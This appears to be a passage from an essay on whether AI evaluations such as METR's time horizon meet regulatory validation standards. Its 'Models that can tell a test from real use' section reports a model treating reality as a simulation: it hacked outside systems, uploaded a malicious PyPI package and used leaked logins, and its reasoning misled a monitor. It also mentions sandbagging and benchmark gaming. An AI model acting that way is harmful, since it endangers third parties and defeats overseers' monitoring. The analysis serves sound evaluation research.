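Regulation B requires a credit score to rest on accepted statistics and to separate good borrowers from bad ones. The time horizon does well by that standard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the curves to METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for models, except for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, which models find about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from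 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Allowing for this moved some older models' horizons outside METR's margins of error, but it hardly changed the models' overall ranking by capability.

The rule for borrowed scores would be harder to meet, since it requires a lender to test the score on its own customers. A software company that relied on METR's figure would likewise have to compare it with how often models finish the company's own tasks. The company's records could still overstate how often a model would succeed across all its work, because staff may keep back the tasks they expect the model to fail.

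*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, since Naam derived the METR-style figures from a different index of AI ability. A company could correct for a constant gap by dividing METR's figure by a fixed number, but Naam found the gap widening between June and October, so a correction worked out in June would soon have been too small.

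General measures of AI ability are poorly suited to the device rules. Suppose a company wants to sell software that drafts discharge letters for hospital patients, and its application to FDA cites the time horizon of the underlying language model. The figure would be of little use to FDA because it measures performance on coding tasks, not letters, and because METR tested the model with tools METR chose, not as part of the company's product. A 50% success rate would also be an odd standard for a medical device. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

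Parts of METR's method would still satisfy a device reviewer. METR keeps its practice tasks separate from its main tasks, as FDA recommends for tuning data and test data. It has also looked for the kind of drop in performance that IDx-DR, the eye-disease detector, showed when it moved from laboratory images to real clinics. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. Newsroom America reports that one open-ended task in the November update asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

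The Code of Practice calls for tests that are sound in themselves, informative about the world outside the test, and repeatable by others. METR would do well on most of this. It runs each task several times, looks for cheating, checks that the model had a large enough computing budget, and lists the ways in which its tasks are easier than real jobs. The weakest part is its data on how long the tasks take people. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate instead. It also leaves out failed attempts, so if three people finish a task and a fourth gives up after ten hours, the fourth doesn't affect the length METR assigns to the task.

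ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, checked how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Taking account of failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and they would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another.

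A forecaster who cares about the speed of progress can tolerate an error of 2.3 times, which equals about four months of progress at the current doubling time, but a company that uses the figure as a limit can't. Suppose a company decides under the Code that any model with a 40-hour horizon needs extra safeguards, and its new model measures 27 hours. The true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. To be safe, the company would have to add the safeguards once a model measures about 17 hours.

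### What other benchmarks measure

Outsiders have examined the time horizon far more closely than most AI tests. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 expert reviewers assessed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks in 445 articles from leading conferences. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. If one model scores 82% on 500 questions and another scores 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about five points, so the difference could easily be chance. A regulator who saw only the scores could rank the two models in the wrong order.

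The reviewers also found weak links between what a benchmark was supposed to measure and the tasks it used. A hospital model that learns from recorded falls has the same fault, but it can be checked against a count of actual falls, and a benchmark for "reasoning" or "safety" has no equivalent count. The article includes a checklist for benchmark developers, but they aren't required to use it.

Expert review doesn't always settle what a test measures. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) presents a platform for testing how AI affects people's wellbeing, learning and relationships, and reports the judgments of 19 outside experts recruited to check it. The experts read simulated conversations and decided whether each one tested the right thing and whether the AI had passed. On the four measures that several experts rated, two experts gave the same answer between 44% and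 73% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. In ten of 33 assessments, the expert recommended changing the measure's label.

An automatic grader can't be more accurate than the standard it has to match, and the experts hardly agreed on a standard for some of these measures. An employer that validates a test against supervisors' ratings has a similar problem, but it can use production figures if the supervisors disagree.

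A single score can also hide how often a model fails. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. Testers then ask each question five times, in slightly altered versions, and count it as passed only if the model is right every time. On that measure, it scores 86%.

The lower figure is closer to the consistent performance that the device rules call for. How serious that figure is depends on the pattern of the errors. A model that got a random 3% of its answers wrong would be right five times in a row 86% of the time, and a user could catch many of those errors by asking twice. If the model fails on particular versions of a question, asking again won't help, but a developer can find those versions and list them in the instructions.

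METR's data look more like the latter. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if each run were an independent draw from METR's curve, all of a model's runs on a task would end the same way about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less than six times the evidence of one run.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

The formula behind a defendant's risk score stays the same when researchers study it, but a language model may behave differently if it has signs that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish tests from ordinary use across 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Models have become much more capable since then.

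A model's ability to recognize a test doesn't show that it behaves differently during one. But it weakens any argument that the model is safe because it behaved well in testing, and the Code allows companies to make that argument. Under the Code, testers should guard against deception, but testers who make a scenario more realistic can't be sure they have removed every sign of a test.

The clearest evidence that models can behave differently in tests and in real use comes from cases in which they treated the real world as a test. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its Claude models and found three incidents in which a model had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth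 incident and found no others as serious.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

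Anthropic's assessment, published in September, reviewed the record to determine whether that was an honest mistake. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions. When the researchers replayed the decision to upload the package and added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned far more often that it might be real but uploaded the package about as often as before. It abandoned the upload to the real PyPI only when a line in the record explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of the replays.

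Anthropic had no warning of this from its pre-release tests. Those tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but Anthropic has now added one. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

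In the Code's terms, the tests before release lacked external validity. Documentation would not have revealed this, because a company can list only the differences between its test and the real world that it has thought of. Product law deals with this problem partly through monitoring after sale, and Anthropic also learned more from its records of what models had done than from its tests. But that works only if someone reads the records properly. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, and one of its new monitors would have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

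### Withheld tasks, redacted evidence and short-lived models

Test designers keep questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. METR publishes its analysis code and results and keeps some of its tasks private. Outsiders can therefore check how METR calculated the time horizon from the results, but they can't rerun all the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian were able to improve the curves using the published material, which would not have been enough to find a private task with a faulty marking program.

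Publishing the tasks can make an evaluation easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* notes that descriptions of many of the tasks are public, and that the original suite had only six tasks lasting between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained its model on such contests could have raised the model's time horizon without making it better at other work. The article doesn't show that any developer did this, and the suite has since grown, but a law that attached consequences to time horizons would give developers more reason to do it.

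Evidence from inside companies is harder still to check. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing but have to take METR's word for what it showed.

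Confidential evidence is normal in regulated industries. The FDA sees data on medical devices that it never publishes, and people accept this because the agency can refuse to let a device on the market. METR has no such power. The nearest equivalent in AI is the EU's AI Office, which can demand the evidence itself, so redaction would matter less for compliance with the Code than for public debate.

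Time is also an obstacle. METR says that measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks, and it had not published time horizons for several notable models months after their release. Studies that wait for real outcomes take much longer; the federal prison score, for example, needs a three-year follow-up. If horizons keep doubling at the rate METR reports, then by the end of even a one-year study, the newest model's horizon would be about ten times as long as that of the model studied.

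One way around this is to validate the test instead of each model. If a test's results had matched real performance for several generations of models, a regulator would have some reason to trust it for the next, much as FDA trusts a testing protocol it has approved for future versions of a device. But Nguyen and Fithian caution that the roughly steady relation between human time and difficulty holds for the tasks METR has used so far, and longer tasks may not follow it.

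### Validating a model or validating a use

Researchers who study measurement think AI testing should borrow methods from psychology and political science. A tester would first define what the test is meant to measure, then show that its results agree with other tests of the same thing and don't track something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 benchmarks, and researchers have also used it to test COMPAS, the American risk score.

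The approach has already produced useful warnings. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies, covering video understanding and a broad range of paid work, in which the time a task takes people was a poor guide to whether a model could do it. So a time horizon can be a sound measure in software and close to meaningless in another field. But a regulator can use these methods only to judge how good a measure is, not to decide whether it is good enough. A legislature that wrote them into law would still have to set the pass mark, or leave it open as Regulation B does.

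NIST's recent work takes a similar approach. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, advises testers to decide what to measure before they choose a benchmark, and covers how to run the tests and report the results. A companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider class they represent. If a model scores 80% on 200 questions and gives the same answers on every run, its accuracy on those questions is known exactly, but its accuracy on similar questions could still be about five points higher or lower. Both documents are voluntary, like NIST's risk framework.

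Many people who test AI models for dangerous abilities think requiring outcome data asks for too much. In their view, a test only has to show what a model can do. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, they can conclude that it has the skill without waiting for a real attack. It would also be odd to require data on outcomes that the tests are meant to prevent.

This is right about successes, provided the model didn't cheat and hadn't seen the answer in training. But companies mostly use these tests to show that a model falls short of a limit, and a low score may only mean that the elicitation was poor or the model held back. A time horizon isn't a strict lower bound either, because METR's figures for how long tasks take people can push it up as well as down. METR thinks the people it hires take longer on its tasks than professionals who know the project would, which would make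 the horizon too long as a guide to real jobs. Someone who relies on a low score needs an estimate of how much better the model could do, based on evidence from outside the test, such as what users get the model to do in the months after release.

Others doubt that anyone can validate a general model at all. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an output does harm depends on how it is used. A model that writes a polite business email has no information about whether the sender will attach a virus to it. Van Calster and colleagues had made a similar point about hospital models, whose performance varies from one hospital to another.

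This view is implicit in most of the laws in the earlier sections. Regulation B ties validation to a particular group of borrowers, the hiring Guidelines tie it to a particular job, and the device rules tie it to an intended use. The same approach works for a language model once it has a specific use, and it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. A hospital that wants a model to draft letters for discharged patients can decide in advance how many serious errors it will tolerate, have doctors compare 300 drafts with the patients' records, and repeat the check every few months.

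Validation for an intended use is weakest against misuse, because criminals don't tell regulators what they plan to do with a model. A regulator worried about biological weapons can't wait for a specific application to validate, because the model has the same dangerous skill wherever it is used. Before release, only the model itself can be tested. Such tests are easier to defend as a reason for precautions than as proof that a model is safe.

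The validation of each use also applies only to the model that was tested. If the vendor replaces the model used for the discharge letters, the hospital's 300 comparisons no longer apply to the model it is using. A device manufacturer would have to assess that change before making it. A hospital that connects a general-purpose model to its records itself may not learn of the change unless its contract requires the vendor to disclose it.
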